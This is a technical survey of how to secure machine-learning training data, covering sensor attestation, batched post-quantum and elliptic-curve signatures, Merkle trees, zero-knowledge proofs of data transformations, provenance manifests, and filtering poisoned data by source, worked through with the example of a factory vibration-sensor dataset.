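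*Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (Shakiba, Ghaeini and Dorri Nogoorani, 2026) does part of this for electricity meters. A trusted execution environment (TEE) hashes a meter's data into a Merkle tree and authenticates the top value with a message authentication code (MAC) and a fresh random number. This protects readings only once they are in the tree.

### Attestation in federated learning

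Other designs for federated learning check the device before it trains. In *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (Singh, Roy and So, 2025), each device sends an attestation token signed by its TPM before every training round. A regional server checks the token and looks up the device's trust score, which must be above 0.6.

A new device starts with a score of 0.7 and gains 0.02 after each good round. A failed attestation or an update that looks too different from the others halves the score. Since the maximum score is 1, one halving always puts a device below 0.6 and into quarantine. It can return after passing five attestations in a row. This is strict for an honest device with unusual data, such as the only sensor on an unusual machine.

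The token shows that the right software was loaded before the round, but not that this software did the training. An intruder who hijacked the program after it loaded could return any weights. Singh and colleagues rely on statistical checks to catch such updates. With 30 percent of devices training on false labels, their system kept 93.2 percent accuracy, compared with 90.1 percent for the best of the other methods tested. That result is of little use for judging the attestation, which can't detect false labels. They give two different figures for the chance of wrongly accepting a device, one in ten million and one in a million. Their tests used a software emulator instead of a real TPM, so the results can't confirm either figure for hardware.

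*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system that monitors the training itself. Sentinel adds instructions to the training program so that it reports each important step to a recorder in the TEE. The recorder logs the order of the steps and how the program used the data, weights and settings. At the end of the round, the TEE signs this record together with the new weights and the server's challenge. The server rejects the update if the program took an unexpected path or changed a value in the wrong place.

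On Raspberry Pi 5 computers, Sentinel made training 8.7 to 20 percent slower. It reduced the success rate of the targeted attacks to zero, while the same attacks succeeded more than 97 percent of the time against one common statistical defence. The attacks redirected the program to malicious code or replaced the finished weights, which are the kinds of change Sentinel is designed to detect. Physical attacks are outside its scope. Sentinel doesn't make the dataset read-only until training begins, so malware could edit the stored readings before then without being noticed. SLAPP covers that earlier period, but it runs on a microcontroller, which can train only much smaller models than a Raspberry Pi can.

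Spot checks are an alternative to attesting the device. In *OPFL* (2026), each device commits to its training data and result before it learns which steps the verifiers will audit. The verifiers then repeat those steps. This can catch a device that skips the work or invents a result, but it would not catch one that trains correctly on invented readings, because repeating the calculation would give the same answer.

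Device owners may also want proof, since they have to trust the server with their updates. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes attestation in the opposite direction, in which the server combines the updates inside a TEE and sends the devices a signed report of the code it ran.

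## Fitting signatures into the device's power, bandwidth and storage

Each of the factory's sensors takes 100 readings a second, at 6 bytes each. An ordinary elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, so signing every reading would add 6,400 bytes a second to 600 bytes of data. The processor would also be too slow. In *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+*, Chhetri, Dhakal and Gautam (2026) timed ECDSA, the usual elliptic-curve method, on the RP2040, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. One signature took 92.6 milliseconds, but the sensor takes a reading every 10 milliseconds.

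The sensor therefore has to sign many readings at once, which it can do by signing a single hash of them all.

### One signature for an hour of readings

The table shows how much a signature adds to the size of the data it covers. ML-DSA-65 is a post-quantum signature method, designed to resist attack by quantum computers.

| Data under one signature | Size | Added by ECDSA (64 bytes) | Added by ML-DSA-65 (3,309 bytes) |
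|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 6 bytes | 1,067% | 55,150% |
| One second | 600 bytes | 10.7% | 552% |
| One 8-second window | 4,800 bytes | 1.3% | 69% |
| One hour (450 windows) | 2.16 million bytes | 0.003% | 0.15% |

To cover an hour, the sensor hashes each 8-second window, joins the hashes in a Merkle tree and signs the top value. A tree for 450 windows has nine levels of pairing, because 2⁹ = 512, so a separate proof that one window belongs to the hour takes up to

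9 × 32 = 288 bytes

or 6 percent of the window's size. The sensor doesn't normally send these proofs. A server that holds the whole hour can rebuild the tree from the data, and it needs separate proofs only when it passes on some of the windows, for instance to a company that buys only recordings of failing fans.

The sensor doesn't have to store the tree either. Sie (2026), in *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum*, studied the same arrangement for field devices and gives the memory needed for the unfinished part of a tree with k items as

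(log₂ k, rounded up, + 1) × 32 bytes

which is 320 bytes for 450 windows. Hashing is quick as well. At the speed of SLAPP's test board, a 4,800-byte window would take about 12 milliseconds.

Devices that produce little data save the most by batching, but they also take the longest to fill a batch. In Sie's example, a device sends 116-byte records. Adding a separate ML-DSA-44 signature, the smallest in the ML-DSA family, increases each record to 2,536 bytes. With one signature per 100 records, the average is 140 bytes. But a camera that makes a record every ten minutes needs almost 17 hours to collect 100 of them.

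### Time, memory and energy

Chhetri and colleagues measured the times below for the Cortex-M0+, the small processor core in the RP2040. They collected the times for the faster Cortex-M4 from earlier benchmarks.

| Method | Signature (bytes) | Cortex-M0+ at 125 MHz | Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz | Working memory (kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 93 ms | Not given | Not given |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 159 ms | 23 to 72 ms | 5 to 51 |
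| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 257 ms | 145 ms | 6.5 to 78 |
| Falcon-512 | 656 | Not given | 80 ms | About 11 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 | Not given | 46 s | 2.5 |
| LMS (1,024 signatures per key) | 2,508 | Not given | 23 s | Not given |

The higher memory figures for ML-DSA come from plain reference code, and the lower ones come from compact versions. A chip with 32 kilobytes of memory could therefore run ML-DSA, but only with the compact code. The compact ML-DSA-44 takes about three times as long as the fastest version on the same processor.

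The ML-DSA times on the Cortex-M0+ are averages, because the method works by trial and error. The device makes a candidate signature, checks that it would not leak information about the key, and starts again if the check fails. In 10,000 ML-DSA-44 signatures, Chhetri and colleagues found that

time ≈ 80 ms + 29 ms × (attempts − 1)

with an average of about 4.3 attempts. One signature in a hundred took at least 584 milliseconds, and the slowest took 1,157. During that one, a vibration sensor would have had to take 115 readings, so it must be able to interrupt the signing code or let the accelerometer store readings in the meantime. The variation does no harm to a signature that is due once an hour.

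The energy figures are less reliable because Chhetri and colleagues estimated them, multiplying each time by 79.2 milliwatts, a figure from the chip's datasheet. That gives 7.3 millijoules for an ECDSA signature and 20 millijoules for an ML-DSA-65 signature. On these estimates, signing every 8-second window with ECDSA would drain a 2,375-joule coin cell in a month, while signing once an hour with ML-DSA-65 would drain it in 13 years.

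Gillot, Buchanan and Tehrani (2026), in *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures*, measured energy with a USB power meter, but on Raspberry Pi computers, which are much more powerful than a typical sensor. They found ML-DSA comparable to elliptic-curve methods in energy and speed on every board. On the RP2040, the estimate for an ML-DSA-44 signature is 72 percent higher than for an ECDSA one, although the two implementations came from different software libraries. *Energy-Aware Digital Signatures for Embedded Medical Devices* (2019) calculated that a 2,200 mAh battery would last for 6,173 ECDSA signatures on a small microcontroller. That implies several joules per signature, hundreds of times the estimate for the RP2040. Because estimates vary this much, anyone designing a battery-powered sensor should measure energy use on the actual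 board.

Sending a post-quantum signature can take far more energy than computing it. In *Practical Post-Quantum Cryptography for Bandwidth Constrained or Non-Terrestrial Networks*, Eichen, Llosa and colleagues (2026) modelled NB-IoT, a type of mobile network for low-power devices. They assumed 200-byte packets with 80 bytes of overhead, each taking about 48 millijoules to send. Even with no packet loss, an ML-DSA-65 signature would then need 28 packets and 1.3 joules, more than 60 times the estimate for computing it. This is negligible for the vibration sensor, since an hour of its readings fills 18,000 packets, but an electricity meter that sends one packet an hour would have to send 29.

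Secure elements are more limited. The widely used ATECC608 computes ECDSA signatures but not ML-DSA ones, and its largest storage slot holds 416 bytes, while an ML-DSA-65 private key takes up 4,032 bytes. *Zirah* (Bin Junaid, 2026) describes a file-signing device that uses an ATECC608 for ECDSA and an ordinary microcontroller for ML-DSA-65. The ML-DSA signature took a median of 157 milliseconds on a Cortex-M4, including partial masking, which splits secret values into random parts so that the chip's power use reveals less about them. A complete signing operation took under 0.8 seconds.

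Bin Junaid copied the ML-DSA key out of memory on an earlier board, before turning on the microcontroller's protection against debuggers, and used it to make a valid signature without the device. The ECDSA key stayed safe inside the secure element. Bin Junaid published no logs of this experiment, but the result is unsurprising for a key in unprotected memory.

### When a shared key is enough

A MAC avoids most of this overhead. In August 2025 NIST published a standard for devices too small for ordinary cryptography, based on the Ascon family of algorithms. It includes Ascon-AEAD128, which encrypts and authenticates data, a hash function, and two variants that produce hashes of adjustable length. NIST (2025) says Ascon also makes it easier to protect a device against attackers who infer its key from its timing or power use.

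The standard has no dedicated MAC yet, although NIST's *Lightweight Cryptography* mentions plans to consider one. A sensor can instead use Ascon-AEAD128 to authenticate its readings without encrypting them. The tag is 16 bytes, or 0.3 percent of the size of an 8-second window. Each message needs a number that the sensor has not used before with that key, which a counter can supply.

In hardware, Ascon can be extremely fast. *SensorGuard-RV* describes circuits for a close relative, Ascon-128a, that process a four-byte value in

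24/r + 3 clock cycles

where r is the number of rounds (the algorithm's repeated scrambling steps) that the circuit completes in each cycle. The fastest version that could run at 100 MHz completed two, so a value took 15 cycles, or 0.15 microseconds.

A MAC is enough when whoever checks the data is the only one who needs to know it is authentic. If the factory owns the sensors, runs the server and trains the model, MACs protect it against an intruder on the gateway and against an employee who edits stored files without access to the keys.

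The tags are no longer enough once the factory sells its recordings or has to justify them to an auditor, because the factory could have made the tags itself.

Eichen and colleagues argue for shared keys more generally. In their model, opening a connection takes 10.7 joules with post-quantum certificates and 3.6 with shared keys, and the certificates need about twice as much memory. Shared keys are difficult to distribute, so they propose the system that mobile networks already use with SIM cards. Their argument is strong for connections over a poor radio link but weaker for training data, which somebody may have to check long after the connection has closed.

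The vibration sensor can afford both. A MAC on each window and one ML-DSA-65 signature an hour come to

450 × 16 + 3,309 = 10,509 bytes

or 0.5 percent of the hour's data. The server can reject an altered window within seconds, and the signature later provides proof for outsiders.

### The price of batching

With hourly signatures, readings wait in memory for up to an hour before the sensor signs them. Malware that arrives at 10:55 could rewrite the readings from 10:05. A TEE can prevent this if it hashes each window of readings as soon as the window is complete and keeps the unfinished hash tree in protected memory, because a rewritten window would no longer match its hash. Malware that changes readings before the TEE hashes them will succeed with or without batching.

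A power failure also does more damage, because a sensor that loses its unfinished tree in the last minute of the hour leaves more than 440 windows unsigned. Sie suggests that devices forward their records immediately and sign the hashes later, which saves the readings. But if the hashes are lost too, the factory must either discard those windows or rely on their MACs.

If the radio link loses even one window, the server can't rebuild the tree from the other 449, so it can't check any of them. To rebuild it, the server needs only the missing window's hash. The sensor could send all 450 hashes with its signature, which adds 14,400 bytes (0.7 percent). Or it could keep the hashes until the server confirms that the hour is complete.

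The delay rarely matters for training, which may start weeks later. It does matter when the same readings trigger an alarm, and in that case the MAC on each window is the better check.

### Replayed and reordered readings

An old signature stays valid, so an intruder on the gateway could save a healthy hour from sensor 117 and send it again a month later, when the fan is failing. To prevent this, the sensor signs more than the top of the tree:

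Sign(sensor's key, H(sensor's number ‖ n ‖ previous top value ‖ top value ‖ number of windows ‖ start time ‖ end time))

The counter n rises by one each hour, so a replayed batch has a number that the server has already received. In Sie's design, the verifier accepts a batch only if its number is higher than the last one. This stops replays, but it also rejects a genuine batch that arrives after a later one. An archive of training data can instead accept any number it hasn't already received and sort the batches into order.

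Including the previous top value links the hours into a **hash chain**, in which each entry depends on all the earlier ones. *A proof log where each line holds the one before* (Holtzer, 2026) describes a prototype called the Cube that works offline and sends its log to a server through a contractor's phone. The log may concern the contractor, so the server can't simply trust what the phone delivers. Each entry contains a hash of its own content and the previous entry's hash, so changing or removing an entry breaks the chain.

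The first version of the Cube's log had no keys, so anyone could have invented a complete log with correct hashes. The Cube now signs the latest hash, and that one signature covers the whole log up to that point. Holtzer chose a hash chain instead of a Merkle tree because a single server reads every entry. A factory that may sell individual windows of data needs a Merkle tree for each hour, but it can still chain the hours together.

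The Cube originally kept its log in working memory, so a restart erased entries and reset the numbering to one. The counter that numbers the entries has to be kept in permanent memory to survive a restart, but flash memory wears out. Sie puts its life at 10,000 to 100,000 erasures per sector. If the sensor erased the same sector for every 8-second window, even a sector that could take 100,000 erasures would last only nine days. At one erasure an hour, it would last 11 years.

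### Why valid signatures can hide an omission

Suppose 30 of the 450 windows in an hour show a failing fan, and an intruder on the gateway deletes those 30. If the sensor signs each window separately, the other 420 still pass the check, because each signature covers only its own window and can't reveal that others are missing. The deletion poisons the training set even though every remaining window is genuine.

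If each window also carries a signed sequence number, the deletion leaves gaps in the sequence, unless the intruder removes the newest windows, which have no later number after them. The hourly message exposes that loss because it includes the number of windows recorded in the hour. The server can detect a missing hourly message because it expects one every hour. This works because the sensor records on a fixed schedule. A camera that records only when someone presses a button has no expected number of pictures, so its owner can skip inconvenient ones undetected.

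A gap can still look like ordinary radio loss. The Cube therefore keeps its entries until the server returns a signed acknowledgement. If the factory's sensors did the same, bad reception would only delay the data, and a gap that remained after several attempts to resend it would be worth investigating. Holtzer points out that even a complete chain doesn't prove that the device recorded everything it should have.

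### Devices that are offline for days

A counter gives the order of the readings but not their times. The Pixel phone has a protected clock that keeps running offline, but many small devices don't. Zirah has no clock, so it signs times supplied by the attached computer. As Bin Junaid notes, the signature makes later changes to those times detectable but doesn't show that they were correct when signed.

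The server can at least narrow down when an offline sensor signed its messages. Before the sensor disconnects, the server sends it a fresh random number, which the sensor includes in its next signed message. The sensor can't have signed that message, or any later one in the chain, before it received the number. If the sensor reconnects three days later, the server records when the messages arrive. The sensor must have signed them during those three days, in the order of the chain.

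The sensor's own clock then supplies the finer timing. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 5 seconds in three days, which is accurate enough to match a recording with a repair. Malware that controls the clock could still shift the timestamps of readings within the three days. If the clock loses power, the sensor should mark later times as uncertain.

A sensor will probably run out of storage before its clock can no longer be trusted. Three days of vibration readings take up 156 megabytes, and 72 hourly ML-DSA-65 signatures add only 0.24 megabytes. The board that Chhetri and colleagues tested has 2 megabytes of flash, slightly too little for one hour of readings. A sensor that has to delete readings should keep their hashes and sign a record that it deleted them for lack of space. The server can then distinguish this gap from a deletion on the gateway, but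 an attacker can still cause the gap by jamming the radio for long enough.

### Post-quantum signatures now or later

A signature has to remain trustworthy until the last time somebody needs to check it. It may need to last only an hour if the factory verifies its data on arrival and trusts its own archive after that. But Dahme expects that some organisations will have to prove the origin of their training data in ten years, and elliptic-curve signatures may no longer be trustworthy by then.

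Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026), published in October, sets out NIST's final timetable for replacing quantum-vulnerable algorithms. NIST deprecates ECDSA after 2030 and disallows it after 2035, according to Bin Junaid's summary. US federal agencies also have a 2031 milestone for digital signatures, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). A private factory doesn't have to follow this timetable, but its suppliers may.

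Old signed data add less urgency to the switch to post-quantum signatures than old encrypted data add to the switch to post-quantum encryption. An attacker can copy encrypted files today and read them once a quantum computer is available, but copying signatures brings no such benefit. The attacker would use the quantum computer to work out a sensor's private key from its public key, and then sign false readings with old dates. This fails if the factory can show which readings it already had. Its server could put every hour's top value in a dated archive and protect the archive with post-quantum signatures, without any change to the sensors. Sie makes a similar point about records on a blockchain, which remain safe as long as the blockchain's own history does.

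A better reason is that the devices last 10 to 20 years, according to Chhetri and colleagues, so a sensor installed now could still be signing after 2035. An attacker with its private key could then forge new readings, and an archive of old readings would not prevent this. Sie adds that the software and keys of field devices are hard to update remotely. The most urgent key to replace may be the manufacturer's, because anyone who can forge its signature on an update can install any software. The device only has to verify that signature, which on the RP2040 takes 72 milliseconds for ML-DSA-65 and 321 for ECDSA.

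The main argument for waiting to replace ECDSA with ML-DSA is that the key might have to move from the secure element, a tamper-resistant chip, to ordinary memory. ML-DSA would protect against a future quantum computer, but the move would make the sensor easier to attack now. A dual signature avoids this trade-off because the device signs with both methods and the verifier accepts the data only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to defeat both. For the vibration sensor, the two signatures take 3,373 bytes an hour, still less than 0.2 percent of the data.

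The other post-quantum methods suit fewer sensors. Falcon has the smallest signatures but is hard to implement securely on a microcontroller. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers understand well. Gillot and colleagues advise against signing with it on small devices, although 46 seconds of computing once a day might be acceptable. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists an April 2026 draft with further versions of SLH-DSA for keys that sign only a limited number of times. A sensor that signs hourly or daily batches would use its key this way.

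LMS also relies on hashes, but each of its keys can make only a fixed number of signatures. At one signature an hour, the version in the table would run out of signatures after 43 days. A larger version would last 3.7 years. A two-level version would last well over a century, with signatures of about 5,000 bytes. The device must never use the same one-time key twice, because an attacker could combine the two signatures to forge another. Restoring a sensor from a backup could cause this reuse, so Sie recommends a hardware counter that can't run backwards.

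One dual signature an hour uses few enough resources that a new sensor with mains power and enough memory can adopt it now. A battery-powered sensor that sends little data may do better with ECDSA in a secure element and a post-quantum archive on the server, provided its processor has enough spare memory to add ML-DSA in a later update.

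## Checking signed data when the training set is built

Training programs rarely use readings in the form the sensor signed. For the factory's fault detector, a script might filter the noise out of each 8-second window and then compute its spectrum, the strength of the vibration at each frequency. A window holds 800 measurements per axis, and its spectrum has about 400 values, from 0 to 50 vibrations a second. An unbalanced fan that turns 25 times a second appears as a peak near the 200th value. The model can learn from that peak easily, but the spectrum's hash doesn't match the one the sensor signed, so the signature can't be used to verify the spectrum.

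Resizing a photo or saving it as a JPEG causes the same problem. Only lossless compression is harmless, because the verifier can decompress the file and recover the exact bytes the device signed.

### Originals, signed stages and proofs

| Approach | What the training team must trust | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signed original | Its own processing code | Storage | Data that the team may see in full |
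| Check and sign at every stage | The software and key of every stage | Protecting each stage's computer and key | A few known organisations that share a pipeline |
| Prove the processing mathematically | The device and the proof system | Computation | Originals that must stay secret |

The factory should keep its raw readings. A year of them takes up about 3.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. The training team can check the signatures on the raw readings and then run the script itself. An auditor can repeat the calculation later, but should allow for tiny differences instead of comparing hashes, because processors sometimes round numbers differently.

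Sometimes the team can't have the originals, because they are private or too large to send. Each processing stage can then check the signature on its input and sign a record of what it did:

Sign(stage's key, H(input's hash ‖ program version ‖ settings ‖ output's hash))

C2PA, the provenance standard for photos and video, works in a similar way. Fastly's image-resizing service, for instance, keeps a photo's existing manifest and adds a new attestation. But a stage's signature shows only that the holder of its key vouches for the output. Datta, Chen and Boneh object in *VerITAS* that anyone who relies on the signature must trust the editing program and the security of its key, and that open-source editors usually have no way to protect a key.

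### The cost of proving a transformation

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. In VerITAS, an editor publishes an edited photo x and names the edit f, such as a crop. The proof shows that the editor knows an original photo w and a signature σ for which

f(w) = x and Verify(camera's public key, w, σ) = valid

The verifier never sees w and doesn't have to trust the editing software.

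In 2023 Shams, Regnath and colleagues, in *Trusted Single-Source Sensors using SNARKs*, applied the idea to sensor readings. (SNARKs are a family of short proofs that are quick to check.) Their design reads the sensor inside a TEE, which signs the inputs to the proof. Ordinary software on the device, or a gateway, then proves that it correctly updated a moving average:

new average = η × reading + (1 − η) × previous average

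where η sets how much each reading counts. The proof also covers a running measure of how much the readings vary.

A proof system first turns a calculation into simple equations, called constraints. A separate proof for each reading needed 11 constraints. Shams and colleagues reduced this to six for every ten readings by updating the average once per group. On a laptop with simulated temperatures, one proof for ten readings took 7.94 milliseconds to make and 37.28 to verify. The message grew from 244 bytes with an ordinary signature to 1,023 with the proof. They also report about 60 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 3, but that proof used inputs without signatures because their software for signed inputs didn't run on that processor.

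The proof also doesn't cover the weighted sum of the ten readings. Shams and colleagues start their equations from that sum, so something else has to compute it correctly, presumably the TEE. But a TEE that can add up ten readings can also compute the average and sign it, without any proof. The manufacturer must also set up the proof system honestly, because anyone who keeps the secret numbers from the setup can forge proofs. For the factory, ten raw readings take up only 60 bytes, so sending them would take far fewer resources.

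Some later results are faster, but they are hard to compare. *Hermes Seal* (2026), a system for vehicles that share what their sensors perceive, generates a proof in 11 milliseconds, or 5 with a graphics processor. Older software took 300 milliseconds for the same task. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) reports 55 milliseconds on an Apple M1 but 1.05 seconds on a Raspberry Pi. In *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023), a Raspberry Pi took about 30 seconds to prove knowledge of a single ECDSA signature. A device meant for such proofs should therefore use a signature method designed for them.

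Photos are much harder because the proof has to cover the hash of the whole original. SHA-256 scrambles bits in ways that take a huge number of constraints to express. Datta and colleagues instead have the camera multiply the pixel values by a fixed random matrix:

h = A × w

This hash is easy to prove and resists forgery if the pixel values are small, so the proof also shows that each value lies between 0 and 255. But cameras that sign ordinary SHA-256 hashes would need new software. Proving an edit to a 90-megabyte photo took under an hour on a rented server and cost about $2.42. When a more powerful signer, such as an AI company's server, did extra work during signing, the proof took under five minutes and cost $0.09. Proofs for 100,000 training photos would therefore cost $242,000, or $9,000 with the more powerful signer.

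*HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) made such proofs possible on a laptop with 36 gigabytes of memory, where VerITAS ran out of memory on images above 4 megapixels. The table gives the paper's results for cropping away half of a 33-megapixel photo.

| System | Time to prove | Peak memory | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS, fastest version | 403 s | 27.4 GB | 363 MB | 63 s |
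| TilesProof-MT | 1,830 s | 3.1 GB | 0.13 MB | 297 s |
| VIMz | 6,730 s | 9.4 GB | 0.01 MB | 0.5 s |

The uncompressed original is about 100 megabytes, so the fastest system's proof is more than three times as large as the photo it replaces. Such a proof makes sense only if the original has to stay secret. However, VerITAS publishes the rounding errors when it converts a photo to grey, and Greiner and colleagues point out that a verifier might use them to reconstruct the original. HyperVerITAS keeps these errors hidden.

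All these systems use proofs built for particular calculations. General-purpose systems can prove that any program ran correctly, but in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), compiling a small program took a median of 79 seconds with a proof and 0.009 seconds without one. If the factory's script slowed down as much, a one-minute job would take six days.

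Some methods verify simple edits with less computation. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) describes signatures that stay valid after cropping, though not after scaling or blurring. The hourly Merkle tree lets the factory sell single windows of vibration readings that buyers can still verify. For private metadata, *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) describes replacing a photo's location with a proof that the camera was near a chosen public place. Such a proof takes seconds to make and milliseconds to check, but it relies on the location in the original record being correct.

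### VAMP's manifests

Whichever approach it chooses, the team also needs a record of which files went into the model. VAMP, the Microsoft system from 2021, keeps this record in signed manifests for the datasets, the training software and the finished model.

Stokes and colleagues first described three ways to bind a manifest to its data. A static binding is a single hash of the whole file, which suits a script or a small dataset. For a large file, VAMP can hash chunks of equal length, so a verifier can check them in parallel and see which one changed. A box-based binding hashes a media file, such as an MP4 video, by its internal sections and stores the hashes inside the file.

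The published version adds a fourth, the offset-length binding, which records where each protected part begins and how long it is. This helps when a training program reads a text file in minibatches, small groups of examples that it processes together. The rows differ in length, so chunks of equal size would cut through them. With offsets, the program can check each minibatch as it loads. However, someone has to compute new hashes for every minibatch size the team wants to try.

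When a program turns one dataset into another, VAMP creates a transformation manifest that points to the manifests of the inputs. These pointers form a provenance graph. In the factory, the manifest for the spectra would point to the raw readings and the script, and the model's manifest would point to the spectra, the labels and the training code. An auditor could start from the model and trace every input. If a sensor later turned out to be compromised, the auditor could also use the graph to find which models used its data.

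In their threat model, Stokes and colleagues assume that all of VAMP's computing infrastructure is secure, including the operating systems, the manifest database and the software tools. This assumption is the weak point. Malware on the server that computes the spectra could write false ones, and the server would still sign a manifest that correctly pointed to the genuine readings. The pointer records a source for the spectra but doesn't prove that the script produced them.

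If the factory has kept its originals, it can recompute some of the spectra on another computer. When a share q of the spectra is false, the chance of finding at least one among n random checks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 0.5 percent of the spectra are false, a random check of 1,000 has a 99.3 percent chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls below 5 percent if only 48 in a million are false. Computing a spectrum is quick, so the factory should recompute them all.

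Stokes and colleagues also designed VAMP to write each manifest, or its hash, to a ledger that preserves publication order, so the order doesn't depend on the signer's clock.

### Committing to the labels

The sensor's hourly Merkle tree can't include labels, so the training team builds a second tree when it assembles the dataset, as in Dahme's design. Each entry at the bottom of the factory's tree could be

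H(recording's hash ‖ sensor's number ‖ start time ‖ label ‖ labeller's number)

The team signs the top value and the number of entries, and stores them with the model. Changing a single label changes the top value. With a million windows the tree has 20 levels, so a proof that one recording entered the dataset with a particular label takes 640 bytes. The tree doesn't prevent duplicates, so the team should separately check that no recording appears twice. Otherwise an attacker could give a false example more weight in training by repeating it.

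Whoever judged what the recording shows should sign the label. In the factory, the technician who opened the fan should sign it with a personal key. If the data engineer signs all the labels during import, the signatures won't reveal earlier changes to the maintenance notes or show which technician supplied each label. When a program turns notes into labels, it should sign its version number and a link to the signed note. A correction should be a new signed entry that refers to the old one, so an intruder can't pass off a change as the original judgement.

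A single note can affect a large amount of data. If a technician writes that a fan was unbalanced for the past three weeks, the note labels

21 × 10,800 = 226,800 windows

Dahme needed only 48 false labels to hide trucks from a classifier. A second person should therefore approve any note that labels a long period, particularly if it concerns a rare fault, and the test labels should be checked with the same care.

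### Accepting, quarantining or rejecting data

The factory's server can check each hourly message as follows:

1. **Sensor.** Look up the sensor's public key in the factory's own list, never in the message. Reject data from sensors that the factory hadn't enrolled at the time.
2. **Signature.** Verify the signature on the hourly message. Reject the message if it fails.
3. **Windows.** Rebuild the Merkle tree from the 450 windows. If the top value differs, ask the sensor for its list of hashes, reject the windows that don't match it and request new copies.
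4. **Certificate.** Confirm that the certificate was valid when the sensor signed, and that nobody had revoked it by then. Use the server's record of when the message arrived as well as the sensor's own time, because a thief with an old key could backdate a message.
5. **Attestation.** Find the nearest results before and after the hour. Quarantine the data if either is missing, lists unapproved software or shows that debugging was on.
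6. **Counter.** Reject a number that the server has already received. If a number is missing, keep the new data and ask for the missing hour.
7. **Time.** Check that the hour begins after the previous one ended and ends before the message arrived. Quarantine data with inconsistent times or an uncertain clock.

The server accepts data that pass every check. It generally rejects data when a check proves that something is wrong, and quarantines them when evidence is missing or ambiguous. For example, a failed attestation may only mean that the operator forgot to approve a software update. Somebody has to investigate quarantined data, and a shortage of training examples isn't a reason to release them.

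The message could also name its intended recipient. In *CRSF* (2026), a design for combining readings from several sensors, each sensor signs the session, its own identity, the receiving server's identity and a hash of the data. A message meant for one server then fails the check at any other. Naming the recipient suits live measurements better than an archive that the factory may later sell to several buyers.

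These checks need little computing power, since 200 sensors that each sign once an hour produce only 4,800 signatures a day. Operators of very large networks could delegate the checks. *Decentralized IoT Data Authentication with Signature Aggregation* proposes servers near the devices that verify signatures in batches and prove that they did so.

Before training, the team should verify the software and then check the data again, because the data may have been in storage for months since it was checked on arrival. A server that hashes a gigabyte a second needs about an hour for a year of readings. If other programs can write to the files during training, the training program should check each minibatch as it reads it.

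### Unsigned archives and missing machines

The factory may have years of recordings from before it installed signing sensors. It can hash them, put the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest with the current date. The manifest should label the recordings as unsigned at capture, since it can't reveal changes made before it was signed. Nobody should sign the recordings with a sensor's key, which would make them look like verified readings. The team should keep them out of the test set.

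Discarding unsigned data can be worse than keeping it. Suppose only the 80 newest sensors can sign, and they are on the newest machines. If those machines had four of last year's 40 faults, a rule that accepts only signed readings would discard 60 percent of the readings and 90 percent of the faults. The model would learn mainly what healthy new machines sound like. A company that accepts street photos only from phones with secure signing would get a larger share of its photos from places where people buy new phones.

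An attacker can also exploit the rule. Malware on the gateway could flip one bit in every window from a failing fan. The server would correctly reject those windows, and the training set would lose its examples of faults even though no false readings got in. The team should therefore count rejected and quarantined data separately for each machine and fault, and compare the accepted data with the maintenance records. If one kind of machine is nearly absent from the accepted data, the factory can install the next batch of signing sensors on those machines.

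### Using the source to find signed poison

A polluting factory might release a chemical next to a regulator's sensor on a day when the air is otherwise clean. The sensor would sign accurate readings, and a model trained on them might learn that the chemical does no harm. But the signatures show which sensor the readings came from, which makes the poisoned data easier to find.

In 2017 Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed testing all the data from one source together. The method needs a small trusted set, which people have checked by hand or collected under supervision. It then works as follows:

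1. Group the untrusted data by source, for example by sensor.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another without one sensor's data.
3. Test both on the trusted set.
4. If the model without that sensor is more accurate, remove the sensor's data.
5. Repeat for each of the other sensors.

An older method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests data points one at a time. Grouping them by sensor makes the effect of the poison larger and easier to measure, and requires one retraining per sensor instead of one per data point.

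Baracaldo and colleagues tried two attacks on support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes. One attack flipped labels and shifted values in an artificial dataset. The other made calculated changes to images of the handwritten digits 4 and 0. The table gives the accuracy for the artificial dataset when each device contributed 50 data points.

| Compromised devices | Honest data only | No defence | Filtering by source | RONI |
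|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |

With two classes, 50 percent is no better than guessing at random. Filtering by source helped a great deal against heavy poisoning but did slight harm when only 10 percent of the devices were compromised, probably because it also removed honest data. With 100 points per device, the method no longer helped once half the devices were compromised. In a test with two dishonest devices and ten honest ones, the filter needed at least 120 points in the trusted set to do better than no defence, and its detection was close to perfect with 280.

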